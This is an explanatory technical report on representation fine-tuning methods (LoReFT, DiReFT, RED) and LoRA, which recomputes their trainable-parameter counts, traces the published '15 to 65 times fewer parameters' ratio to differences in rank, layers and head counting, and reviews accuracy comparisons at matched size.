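# Parameter-count and compute-efficiency claims for representation fine-tuning

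## What is representation fine-tuning, and how are its parameters counted?

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a family of methods for adapting a pretrained language model to a new task. ReFT trains a few small functions that edit the vectors the model computes while it processes a prompt, and it leaves unchanged the model's billions of pretrained weights, which conventional fine-tuning would update. The name and the best-known versions come from *ReFT* (2024), by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University. ReFT is a kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which adapts a model by training a small set of parameters, and it is usually compared with LoRA, another PEFT method.

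A trainable parameter is a number that training may change. *ReFT* reports using 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review that treats steering hidden states as a form of model adaptation, repeats the ratio. Interpreting this ratio requires knowing where each method places its trainable parameters and how often it repeats them across the model.

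### The frozen model and one training step

A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens and holds a vector of d numbers for each one. Its layers update these vectors one after another. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden representation, or hidden state, at that layer. Much of the ReFT work uses LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers and d = 4096.

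Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) writes the step at layer j as

hʲ = hʲ⁻¹ + Aʲ + Fʲ

where A is the output of the attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and F is the output of the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. All the weights sit inside the attention and feed-forward parts. The stream itself is plain addition and has none, so a method that works by changing weight matrices has nothing to attach to there.

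A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes some examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the target. The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes a gradient for each trainable parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer such as Adam then updates each trainable parameter using stored running averages of its past gradients. When the model is frozen, the optimizer doesn't update its weights or store averages for them. The forward pass still uses all of them, and the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers between the loss and the earliest trained component.

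### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take a frozen weight matrix W that turns an input vector x into Wx. LoRA adds a trained correction:

Wx + BAx

The matrix A reduces x to a short vector of r numbers, and B expands that vector to the length of the output. The number r is the rank, typically far smaller than the dimensions of W. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first and the model starts out identical to the pretrained model. After training, an engineer can merge the correction by adding BA to W and storing the sum as an ordinary matrix, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

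A has r rows, each as long as the input, and B has r columns, each as long as the output. Adapting one matrix therefore requires r × (input dimension + output dimension) trainable parameters, the formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, this is 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

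The total depends on how many matrices LoRA adapts. *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 8.39 million trainable parameters for LoRA at rank 16 on LLaMA-2 7B. The formula gives the same count if LoRA adapts two square attention matrices in each of the 32 layers: 16 × 8192 × 2 × 32 = 8,388,608.

### How the edits work

ReFT grew out of a technique for finding out what a model's internal vectors encode. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a model on one input, overwrites a hidden representation with the value it takes on a second input, and watches the output. If a value from a sentence with a plural subject makes the following verb plural, the overwritten vector carries grammatical number. A refined version overwrites only part of the vector:

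h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the original representation and s is the one from the second input. The r rows of the matrix R are directions in the d-dimensional space. They are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Rh lists the r coordinates of h along those directions. The formula replaces these with the coordinates of s and leaves the part of h perpendicular to those directions unchanged.

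LoReFT, the main ReFT method, keeps this form and drops the second input. Training fits a matrix W and a short vector b that compute the new coordinates from h itself:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

In a toy case with three dimensions and rank 1, let h be (2, 5, 1) and let R pick out the first coordinate, so that Rh is 2. Let W pick out the second coordinate and let b be 2, so that Wh + b is 7. LoReFT replaces the 2 with 7 and returns (7, 5, 1). In a real model, the directions in R are mixtures of all 4096 coordinates, and training determines them.

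DiReFT is a simpler variant without the orthonormality constraint and without the subtraction:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

With the same toy numbers, DiReFT adds 7 to the first coordinate and returns (9, 5, 1). Like a LoRA correction, the edit reduces its input to r numbers and then expands them, and *ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns any LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit, so DiReFT can express every edit that LoReFT can, and the two methods differ in the path that training takes.

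The ablations in *ReFT* partly support this. On four arithmetic benchmarks with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 42.6% accuracy. Dropping only the subtraction gave 42.9%, and dropping only the orthonormality constraint gave 42.4%. DiReFT, which drops both and was tuned separately, reached 40.6%. Removing the Wh term lowered accuracy more, to 37.1%. This removal halves the parameter count and makes the new coordinates the same for every input.

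RED, short for representation editing, is the method that Wu, Liu and colleagues proposed shortly before ReFT. It has no rank at all. Training fits one scaling vector s and one bias vector b for each layer, and the edit multiplies every coordinate of h by the matching entry of s and then adds the matching entry of b:

s ⊙ h + b

The scales start at 1 and the biases at 0, so RED, like LoRA, begins with an unchanged model. RED never mixes coordinates, so it takes less compute than LoReFT but is more limited. The original version applies the edit to the output of each feed-forward part, whereas *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* writes it as acting on the whole residual sum, but the parameter count is the same.

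*ReFT* defines an intervention by a function, a set of token positions, and a layer. After the model computes its representations at that layer, the function replaces those at the chosen positions, and all later layers use the edited values. LoReFT and DiReFT normally edit the representations of a fixed number of tokens at the start of the prompt and a fixed number at its end. RED edits those of every token, including those the model generates, so *ReFT* favors classing it with adapters, which are small trained modules inserted into the network.

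### The count

A LoReFT intervention stores R and W, each with r rows of d numbers, and b, with r numbers, for a total of 2rd + r. DiReFT has the same total. In an example from *ReFT*, a single rank-4 edit on a model with d = 4096 has 32,772 trained parameters, which matches 2 × 4 × 4096 + 4. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, gives 2rd + 1, which is correct only at rank 1 and too low by r − 1 at higher ranks. LoReFT also requires the rows of R to be orthonormal, so slightly fewer values can vary independently than are stored. At rank 8 and d = 4096, the difference is 36 out of the 32,768 entries in R.

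For the reasoning benchmarks on LLaMA-7B, *ReFT* used rank 8 at all 32 layers, with one function per layer shared by all edited positions. Each layer then has 2 × 8 × 4096 + 8 = 65,544 trainable parameters, for a total of 2,097,408, or 0.031% of the model's size. The same calculation for the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 40 layers of width 5120, gives 0.025%. Both percentages match those reported in the paper.

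RED trains 2d parameters per layer, where d is the model's hidden size. LLaMA-2 7B has a hidden size of 4096 and 32 layers, so RED trains 2 × 4096 × 32 = 262,144 parameters, which matches the 0.26 million that Wu, Liu and colleagues report.

| Method and setting, 7B LLaMA model | Formula | Trainable parameters | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, two square matrices in each of 32 layers | r(input + output) per matrix | 8,388,608 | 0.12% |
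| LoReFT, rank 8, 32 layers, one edit per layer | 2rd + r per edit | 2,097,408 | 0.031% |
| DiReFT, rank 16, 8 layers, two edits per layer | 2rd + r per edit | 2,097,408 | 0.031% |
| LoReFT, rank 4, 4 layers, two edits per layer | 2rd + r per edit | 262,176 | 0.0039% |
| RED, 32 layers | 2d per layer | 262,144 | 0.0039% |

At a fixed rank, LoRA's parameter count grows in proportion to d, as the count for a representation edit does. This weakens one argument for editing representations. Wu, Liu and colleagues reason that an edit needs a number of parameters proportional to d, while changing weights needs a number proportional to d², but that is true of full fine-tuning and not of LoRA. On one square matrix, LoRA has 2rd parameters, only r fewer than a LoReFT edit of the same rank. At rank 1 it has 2d, the same as RED's count for a layer. The large differences between published totals come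 from the choice of rank, the number of layers, and the number of places edited within a layer.

The parameter count also depends on whether edited positions share a function, and the published descriptions of this are not quite consistent. *ReFT* formally defines the unshared setting as giving every edited token its own function. The best DiReFT setting for LLaMA-7B was unshared and edited 11 tokens at each end of the prompt. Under that definition, it would have 22 functions per layer and about 23 million parameters. The reported 0.031% fits only if "unshared" means one function for the opening tokens and another for the closing ones. There is a similar discrepancy in *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), an explainer by the same group, which gives 262,000 parameters for an instruction-tuning run with rank-4 edits at four layers. That number requires two functions per layer, but the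 paper's table of settings marks sharing as the best choice, which would give 131,088.

For classification tasks, ReFT also trains an output head that turns the last representation into a choice among labels, but the reported percentages exclude the head's parameters. With RoBERTa-base, an older 125-million-parameter model of width 768, the rank-1 edits at 12 layers have 18,444 parameters, while the first matrix of the standard head has 768 × 768, or 589,824. Excluding the head does not favour ReFT in the ranking, because any fine-tuning method needs one for such tasks, but it means the percentages count only some of the parameters that the optimizer updates.

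A memorisation test in *ReFT* suggests how so few parameters can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a rank-1 edit with constant coordinates, 4,097 parameters in all, on the last token of a short prompt, and tested whether LLaMA-7B would then reproduce the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For most choices of layer, the model reproduced up to 2,048 tokens without error. When the target was a random sequence of tokens, it could recover only about 128. The book was very probably in the pretraining data, so the most likely explanation is that the edit mostly selected text that the frozen weights already held. The parameter count covers only what is added to the model and leaves out the billions of frozen weights that still do most of the computation.

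### Editing a representation and training towards one

Several methods with "representation" in their name train LoRA weights rather than edits to hidden representations, and use those representations only in the loss. The best known is LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023).

LoRRA attaches LoRA matrices A and B to a model's attention weights and trains them on ordinary instruction data. Each example is put into three templates: a neutral one, one that evokes a concept such as honesty, and one that evokes its opposite. The contrast vector is the difference between the frozen model's hidden representations under the two opposed templates. Adding a multiple of this vector to the frozen model's representation of the neutral version gives a target. The loss is the distance between that target and the LoRA-equipped model's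 representation of the same neutral text, measured only over the response tokens. Gradients from this loss update A and B. After training, the matrices can be merged into the model's weights, so the model runs without any edits to its hidden states.

*ReFT* classes LoRRA as a PEFT method rather than a ReFT because LoRRA tunes weights. The paper uses "PEFT" only for weight-based methods, though ReFT is also PEFT in the broader sense of training few parameters. LoReFT, by contrast, edits representations, but its loss for text generation is the standard cross-entropy between predicted and target tokens, with no term for hidden states.

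Surveys tend to group methods that modify weights with methods that modify activations. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) puts both under one heading and gives an example of each. The first is LoRRA, a LoRA module trained towards a truthfulness direction, and the second is a vector optimized on desired and undesired outputs, then added to the activations of new inputs. This grouping makes sense for a survey of ways to control behaviour but not for counting parameters, because LoRRA has as many parameters as LoRA, while the added vector has about d numbers for each layer it modifies.

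### Five things that "efficient" can mean

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and reported savings of very different sizes compared with full fine-tuning. The file stored for each task shrank about 10,000 times, from 350 GB to 35 MB. Training memory fell by a factor of about 3.4, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and training throughput rose by a factor of 1.3, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU. The merged model took the same compute to run as a fully fine-tuned one.

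Only the stored size follows directly from the parameter count. It is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, and it matters most to someone who keeps many adapted versions of one model. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with LoRA and 35 TB as full copies.

Training memory is the peak GPU memory used during a run. Training fewer parameters reduces the memory needed for gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The frozen weights and the intermediate forward-pass results that the backward pass uses must still be held in memory.

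Training time depends on the number of steps and the computation in each step, so it can differ between methods with the same parameter count. In the LLaMA-7B settings above, LoReFT and DiReFT both have 2,097,408 parameters, but *ReFT* describes DiReFT as faster to train because DiReFT doesn't have to keep R orthonormal.

Inference overhead, the extra computation when people use the finished model, depends on whether the trained part merges into the weights and on how many tokens it edits. A LoReFT edit shared across positions has the same parameter count whether it applies to two tokens or two thousand, but the computation grows with each token edited.

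The last quantity is the effort that goes into data and tuning. *What is representation finetuning?* reports 1,000 examples, 262,000 parameters and under 18 minutes together for its instruction-tuning result, but the number of examples is a finding about data, and a method with more parameters might not have needed more examples. Tuning also takes extra runs that the final figure leaves out. For LoReFT on LLaMA-7B, the search space covered six choices of positions, two of sharing, four ranks and four sets of layers, which gives 192 combinations before varying the learning rate. *ReFT* warns that results can be sensitive to these settings.

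## Where does the figure of 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA come from?

*ReFT* lists each method's trainable parameters as a percentage of the model's size. Dividing LoRA's percentage by LoReFT's for each experiment gives ratios that cover the published range. The lowest ratios come from training two RoBERTa models on GLUE, a benchmark of English sentence-classification tasks. Experiments with LLaMA models on commonsense and arithmetic questions give ratios of about 27. The highest ratios come from instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses.

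| Experiment | LoRA | LoReFT | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of full counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, GLUE | 0.239% | 0.015% | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, GLUE | 0.225% | 0.014% | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, reasoning | 0.826% | 0.031% | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, reasoning | 0.670% | 0.025% | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, commonsense | 0.700% | 0.026% | 26.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2 7B, instruction tuning | 0.1245% | 0.0039% | 31.9 | 32.0 |
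| The same, with LoReFT at half the rank | 0.1245% | 0.0019% | 65.5 | 64.0 |

Both ratio columns are calculated from the published percentages and settings; *ReFT* does not report them. The last column uses parameter counts calculated from the ranks, layers and matrices. Its ratios run from 16 to 64, so the published range of 15 to 65 probably reflects rounding: 0.239 divided by 0.015 is 15.9, and the 0.0019% given for the half-rank run is 0.00195% with one more digit.

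### What the ratios are made of

LoRA used more parameters because it had a higher rank and modified the model in more places. On RoBERTa, LoRA had rank 8 and LoReFT had rank 1. LoRA also adapted two matrices per layer while LoReFT made one edit, so the ratio is 8 × 2 = 16. In the instruction-tuning experiment, LoRA had 4 times the rank and adapted all 32 layers, 8 times as many as the four LoReFT edited. Both methods worked at two places in each layer they modified, so the ratio is 4 × 8 = 32. Halving LoReFT's rank doubles the ratio to 64.

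At the same rank, LoRA on one square matrix per layer has almost exactly as many parameters as LoReFT, so none of the factors in these products comes from editing representations instead of changing weights.

*ReFT* considers a version of this, noting that LoRA applied only to the attention output matrix would resemble its own edits to the residual stream. It sets the idea aside because earlier work had found that LoRA performs worse when it adapts only attention matrices. That finding is a reason to expect lower accuracy from a small LoRA, but it does not show how much accuracy the extra parameters add.

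### The LoRA baseline for reasoning

*ReFT* takes the LoRA scores in its reasoning comparisons from earlier papers rather than from new training runs. The arithmetic scores come from *LLM-Adapters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), and the commonsense scores come from *DoRA* (2024), which introduces a LoRA variant that trains the magnitude of a weight matrix separately from its direction.

Hu, Wang and colleagues chose their LoRA settings for accuracy. In their tests of LLaMA-7B on six sets of maths problems, LoRA did best when it adapted both the attention and the feed-forward parts of the model. They then tried ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy rose from 60.0% at rank 8, the usual choice, to 61.9% at rank 32, so they used 32 from then on.

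The reported 0.826% is consistent with applying LoRA at rank 32 to the query, key and value matrices and two feed-forward matrices in each layer. The query, key and value matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so LoRA adds 8,192 parameters to each per unit of rank. The feed-forward matrices have dimensions of 4,096 and 11,008, so it adds 15,104 to each. The total is 54,784 per layer per unit of rank, or 56,098,816 across 32 layers at rank 32. This is 0.826% of the model's size if that size includes LoRA's own parameters.

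The same five matrices also reproduce the 0.670% for LLaMA-13B and the 0.700% for Llama-3 8B. The count also works for DoRA, which, as *ChainDoRA* (2026) explains, adds a vector of magnitudes to LoRA's parameters for each matrix. With one magnitude per output coordinate, the totals are 0.838% at rank 32 and 0.427% at rank 16, which match the figures listed for DoRA and its half-rank version.

Changing the rank or the choice of matrices changes the ratio a great deal, as these counts for LLaMA-7B show:

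| LoRA setting, all 32 layers | Trainable parameters | Multiple of LoReFT's 2,097,408 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, five matrices (the published baseline) | 56,098,816 | 26.7 |
| Rank 16, five matrices | 28,049,408 | 13.4 |
| Rank 8, five matrices | 14,024,704 | 6.7 |
| Rank 4, two square matrices | 2,097,152 | 1.0 |
| Rank 1, five matrices | 1,753,088 | 0.84 |
| Rank 1, two square matrices | 524,288 | 0.25 |

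At rank 1, LoRA on the same five matrices has about 1.75 million parameters, 16% fewer than LoReFT. At the usual rank of 8, LoRA would have had about 7 times as many parameters as LoReFT. By Hu, Wang and colleagues' measurements, the rank-8 LoRA would have been 1.9 percentage points less accurate than the larger one. That accuracy figure is uncertain because *ReFT* reports that test questions from three of the six maths sets had leaked into the training data.

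The commonsense results also suggest that the LoRA baseline was larger than it needed to be. On LLaMA-7B, half-rank DoRA used about half as many parameters as LoRA and averaged 77.5%, compared with LoRA's 74.7%. LoReFT averaged 80.2%, but it used only 14 times fewer parameters than half-rank DoRA.

*ReFT* used the standard published LoRA baseline, not an inflated one. NVIDIA lists the same LoRA result, at 0.83% of parameters, in its summary of DoRA's performance. LoRA was also one of the smaller methods in the comparison: the two adapter methods had 1.953% and 3.542%. But Hu, Wang and colleagues looked for the most accurate LoRA, whereas *ReFT* advises users to start with edits at all layers and then remove some, depending on how they want to balance performance and parameter count. For instruction tuning, the *ReFT* researchers searched only ranks 1 to 6 and at most four layers, so every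 setting they tried was small.

A low parameter count is also easy to reach if accuracy doesn't matter. Prefix tuning trains a few artificial tokens placed before the input. On LLaMA-7B, it trained parameters equal to 0.039% of the model's total, nearly as few as LoReFT, but averaged only 64.6% on the commonsense questions. The ratio is informative only alongside accuracy, and the fairest test would compare LoReFT with a LoRA of about the same size.

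### RED's earlier figures

Wu, Liu and colleagues reported the ratios of 16 and 32 before *ReFT*, in their paper on RED. They found that RED has 16 times fewer trainable parameters than rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa and 32 times fewer than rank-16 LoRA on LLaMA-2 7B. *ReFT* matched LoReFT's parameter count to RED's in both experiments and took the LoRA scores from the RED paper, so its ratios are the same.

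Wu, Liu and colleagues also report that RED trains 7,200 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large and 25,700 times fewer on LLaMA-2 7B. These figures are the model's parameter count divided by RED's (355 million / 49,152 and 6.74 billion / 262,144). Any method that trains a small add-on gets a large figure this way. For example, rank-16 LoRA trains about 800 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning on LLaMA-2 7B.

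Unlike most of these comparisons, one of RED's tests included a deliberately small LoRA. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, to turn structured data into sentences. They scored the output with five metrics, including BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts.

| Method on GPT-2 medium | Trainable parameters | Multiple of RED's count | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
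| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.79 million | 16 | 67.43 |
| RED with extra edits in the attention part | 0.25 million | 5 | 66.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.10 million | 2 | 64.51 |
| RED | 0.05 million | 1 | 64.86 |

RED used 16 times fewer parameters than rank-8 LoRA, but its BLEU score was about 2.6 points lower. Rank-1 LoRA scored about the same as RED with twice as many parameters. Even that twofold difference comes from LoRA adapting two matrices per layer while RED makes one edit.

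Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that RED beat rank-1 LoRA on four of the five metrics, but the printed scores are equal on one of those four. The BLEU lead of 0.35 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.40 across RED's three runs. The METEOR lead of 0.21 is well outside the variation across those runs, so RED may be slightly better at this size. The version of RED with extra edits shows that RED, like LoRA, gains from more parameters.

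The same researchers argue that LoRA has far more parameters than it needs. They cite Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020), who found that RoBERTa-base could reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning with 896 trainable parameters. LoRA typically uses about 300,000. If this is right, weight-based methods could also use fewer parameters. VeRA, a variant of LoRA, already does, and *ReFT* lists it as training 0.017% of the parameters in RoBERTa-large, close to LoReFT's 0.014%.

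### Counting the classification head

The ratio of 16 on GLUE also depends on leaving out the classification head, which both methods train from scratch. The head that *ReFT* describes has two weight matrices, each with a bias vector. For RoBERTa-base and a two-label task, the first matrix and its bias have 590,592 parameters and the second pair has 1,538, for a total of 592,130. That is twice the size of the LoRA update and 32 times the size of the LoReFT edits.

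| RoBERTa-base, two labels | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 294,912 | 887,042 |
| LoReFT, rank 1 | 18,444 | 610,574 |
| Ratio | 16.0 | 1.5 |

For RoBERTa-large, including the head's roughly 1.05 million parameters also reduces the ratio, from 16 to 1.7. The figures that include the head were calculated for this report and don't appear in *ReFT*.

Leaving the head out of the count makes sense for comparing how the two methods adapt the model's internal computation, but a user has to store a head for each task. At four bytes per parameter, including the head would increase the LoRA file from about 1.2 MB to 3.5 MB and the LoReFT file from about 0.07 MB to 2.4 MB. This doesn't affect the ratios from the LLaMA experiments, because the model answers by generating text and no new head is trained.

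Papers also differ in which parameters they count, which makes percentages from separate papers hard to compare. *EDoRA* (2025) lists a rank-4 DoRA run on GLUE with 442,000 trainable parameters, or 0.82% of the model. In a 125-million-parameter model such as RoBERTa-base, 442,000 parameters would be 0.35%. Adding a head of 592,000 parameters brings the share to 0.83%, so the 0.82% probably includes the head, although the 442,000 doesn't. Dividing 0.82% by LoReFT's 0.015% would give a ratio of 55, most of it due to the head.

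### From "parameter-efficient" to "efficient"

The abstract of *ReFT* describes the learned edits as 15 to 65 times "more parameter-efficient than LoRA", a comparison of parameter counts. The conclusion repeats the range but shortens the wording to "more efficient than LoRA". Without "parameter", a reader could take the figure to mean savings in memory, training time or running cost, which the percentages behind it don't measure.

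The conclusion also uses "efficiency" in another sense. Just before giving the range, it describes DiReFT as trading some performance for "increased efficiency" compared with LoReFT. The two have equal parameter counts in the LLaMA-7B experiments, so "efficiency" there must refer to DiReFT's shorter training time.

Wu, Liu and colleagues make a similar inference in their introduction. They state that RED adjusts 25,700 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, then conclude that it is "both storage and computation efficient". The lower parameter count implies a saving in storage, but a saving in computation needs separate evidence.

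## Does representation fine-tuning still match LoRA when both have the same number of parameters?

Experiments published in 2026 compare representation fine-tuning with LoRA at roughly equal parameter counts, and neither consistently performs better. Training fewer parameters is more efficient only if accuracy is equal, and the original ReFT experiments didn't test LoRA with as few trained parameters as LoReFT.

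### The 2024 accuracy results

In the *ReFT* experiments, LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction following, lost on arithmetic, and came out about level on GLUE.

| Test | Model | LoRA | LoReFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, average of eight sets | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | +5.5 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.3 | +2.8 |
| | Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 81.8 | +4.2 |
| | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | +5.8 |
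| AlpacaEval win rate | Llama-2 7B | 81.48 | 85.60 | +4.1 |
| Arithmetic, average of four sets | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | −4.3 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | −1.5 |
| GLUE, average of eight tasks | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 | −0.5 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | +0.1 |

The commonsense questions are multiple-choice, and the model answers without writing out its reasoning. The researchers trained on about 170,000 pooled examples and averaged three runs. For instruction tuning, they trained on UltraFeedback, a set of requests paired with highly rated responses. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges whether a model's response is better than one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. LoReFT kept most of its lead at half the rank (84.12%) and still scored 81.91% with only 1,000 training examples.

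Other results from the same experiments suggest that editing representations doesn't explain all of LoReFT's lead. On Llama-3 8B, half-rank DoRA, which changes weights like LoRA, averaged 85.0% on the commonsense questions, 4.2 points above LoRA and 1.6 below LoReFT. In instruction tuning, RED edits representations with the same number of parameters as LoReFT, but its win rate was 81.69%, almost the same as LoRA's. LoReFT's 3.9-point lead over RED must come from the form or position of its edits, or from differences in training.

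LoReFT trailed LoRA by the most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that usually take several steps. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT solved 26.0% of the problems and LoRA solved 37.5%. The researchers suggest that LoReFT did worse because the task is harder and the output is longer. LoReFT edits the representations of only a few prompt tokens, and they argue that the effect of these edits weakens as the model generates more text. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because they chose LoReFT's settings using problems held out from the GSM8K training set.

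The LoRA scores all come from earlier papers, so the two methods didn't go through the same tuning. *ReFT* itself criticises much of the PEFT literature for tuning directly on test sets, which inflates scores and makes comparisons unfair, and asks for benchmarks that give each method the same compute or time for tuning. If the copied LoRA scores benefited from tuning on test sets, LoReFT's true lead is larger than the table shows. But those scores could also be too low, because the earlier researchers may have searched too few settings. The training schedules differed too. LoReFT trained for 6 epochs (passes through the data) on commonsense and 12 on arithmetic, with separate runs at 3.

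### Comparisons at equal size

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match in parameter count. Four of the researchers, including Arora and Wu, also worked on *ReFT*. *PreFT* is mainly about adapters that act only on the prompt, but the researchers also trained ordinary versions that act on every token, which allow a direct comparison of LoRA with DiReFT.

Their LoRA adapts all seven weight matrices in each layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, that comes to 2.62 million parameters at rank 1. DiReFT applied at every layer has 2.10 million at rank 8 and 4.19 million at rank 16, so it would need a rank of about 10 to match LoRA's count.

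The DiReFT in this comparison is an improved version of the 2024 one. It edits every token, including those the model generates, because the researchers think that editing only part of the prompt limits how much ReFT can learn. It also starts training with no edit, as LoRA does, whereas the original ReFT code starts with a random edit that disturbs the model before training begins. Finally, it scales the edit by 1/√r so that one learning rate (the size of each training update) works across values of the rank r.

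The first test was supervised training of the base model on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. The score is the average of results on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check).

| Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens | Trainable parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0 | 13.9 |
| DiReFT, rank 1 | 0.26 million | 46.4 |
| DiReFT, rank 4 | 1.05 million | 50.6 |
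| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.62 million | 49.6 |
| DiReFT, rank 16 | 4.19 million | 52.7 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.5 million | 48.9 |
| DiReFT, rank 64 | 16.8 million | 52.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 41.9 million | 51.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 168 million | 49.7 |

The parameter counts were calculated from the formulas and the model's dimensions. DiReFT is slightly ahead here, since rank-4 DiReFT beats rank-1 LoRA with fewer parameters. Most of rank-16 DiReFT's lead comes from GSM8K, where it scored 53.2% and rank-1 LoRA scored 44.8%. But GSM8K scores depend heavily on the learning rate. Rank-1 DiReFT scored 49.7% at the rate Lanpouthakoun and colleagues selected by held-out loss and 58.5% at a lower rate, a gap about as large as the one between the methods. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, rank-1 LoRA scored 17.7, between rank-16 DiReFT at 17.5 and rank-64 DiReFT at 18.6.

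Held-out loss, the error in predicting text kept out of training, is a less noisy measure, and lower is better. The researchers report it for the instruction-tuned Llama models.

| Model and training data | LoRA, rank 1 | DiReFT, rank 8 | DiReFT, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu-3 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tülu-3 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, OpenThoughts | 1.393 | 1.402 | 1.375 |

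OpenThoughts is a dataset of long, step-by-step reasoning. In two of the three rows, the rank-1 LoRA result matches or falls between those of the two DiReFT runs, as expected if the methods are equally good per parameter. In the third, LoRA does slightly better.

The second test used reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the model's answers and training reinforced the correct ones. The roughly matched pair here is rank-1 LoRA and rank-8 DiReFT, which has 20% fewer parameters. The appendix to *PreFT* includes runs at other learning rates, some with much better results than those in the main text.

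| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in % | Untrained | LoRA, main results | DiReFT, main results | LoRA, best in appendix | DiReFT, best in appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.8 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 66.9 |
| MATH, competition problems | 17.1 | 14.9 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 23.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.2 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 42.7 |

In the main results, the methods tie on GSM8K, DiReFT leads on MATH and LoRA leads on HumanEval. In the best appendix runs, LoRA leads on GSM8K and DiReFT leads on MATH and HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to tell which method is better there. The appendix figures also need caution because the researchers tried more learning rates for some settings than for others, and because picking the best run by test accuracy is a practice that *ReFT* criticises.

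*PreFT* reports many significance tests, but none compares LoRA with DiReFT. The asterisks in its tables mark differences between the prompt-only and all-token versions of the same method, and its two overall tests make the same comparison. They showed no significant difference in supervised training (p = 0.083) and a small but significant one in favour of all-token adapters in reinforcement learning (p = 0.014). "No significant difference" in this paper therefore can't support a claim that ReFT equals LoRA. The evidence for parity is that the two methods' scores are close and that which one scores higher varies from test to test.

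### Long outputs and the arithmetic gap

Comparing prompt-only adapters with ones that edit every token also tests the explanation for LoReFT's arithmetic losses. After supervised training on GSM8K, rank-8 DiReFT solved 47.7% of the problems when it edited only the prompt and 57.2% when it edited every token. LoRA at the same rank solved 56.1% and 60.8%, respectively. Restricting the edits to the prompt therefore lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9.5 points for DiReFT and 4.7 for LoRA. With every token edited, DiReFT came within 4 points of a LoRA with ten times as many parameters.

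It is less clear that the adapter's influence fades as the output gets longer. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues expected it to fade, with the model gradually returning to its untrained behaviour, and tested this on 120 writing tasks with target lengths of up to tens of thousands of words. Prompt-only LoRA followed the length instructions as well as all-token LoRA at every length. Prompt-only DiReFT wrote far too much whatever the target length, and reached the 32,768-token limit on most requests for 2,000 words or more. Raising its rank to 128 didn't help. The prompt edits still had a strong influence late in the output, but the model no longer adjusted how much it wrote to the requested length.

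The researchers also write that the GSM8K gap doesn't recur on MATH. That holds for most of their runs with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. But on Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-only DiReFT trailed the all-token version at all three ranks, by 1.1 to 6.9 points. The 2024 losses were probably due in large part to where LoReFT made its edits. ReFT users can change this, but doing so adds overhead when the model runs.

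### How small LoRA can be

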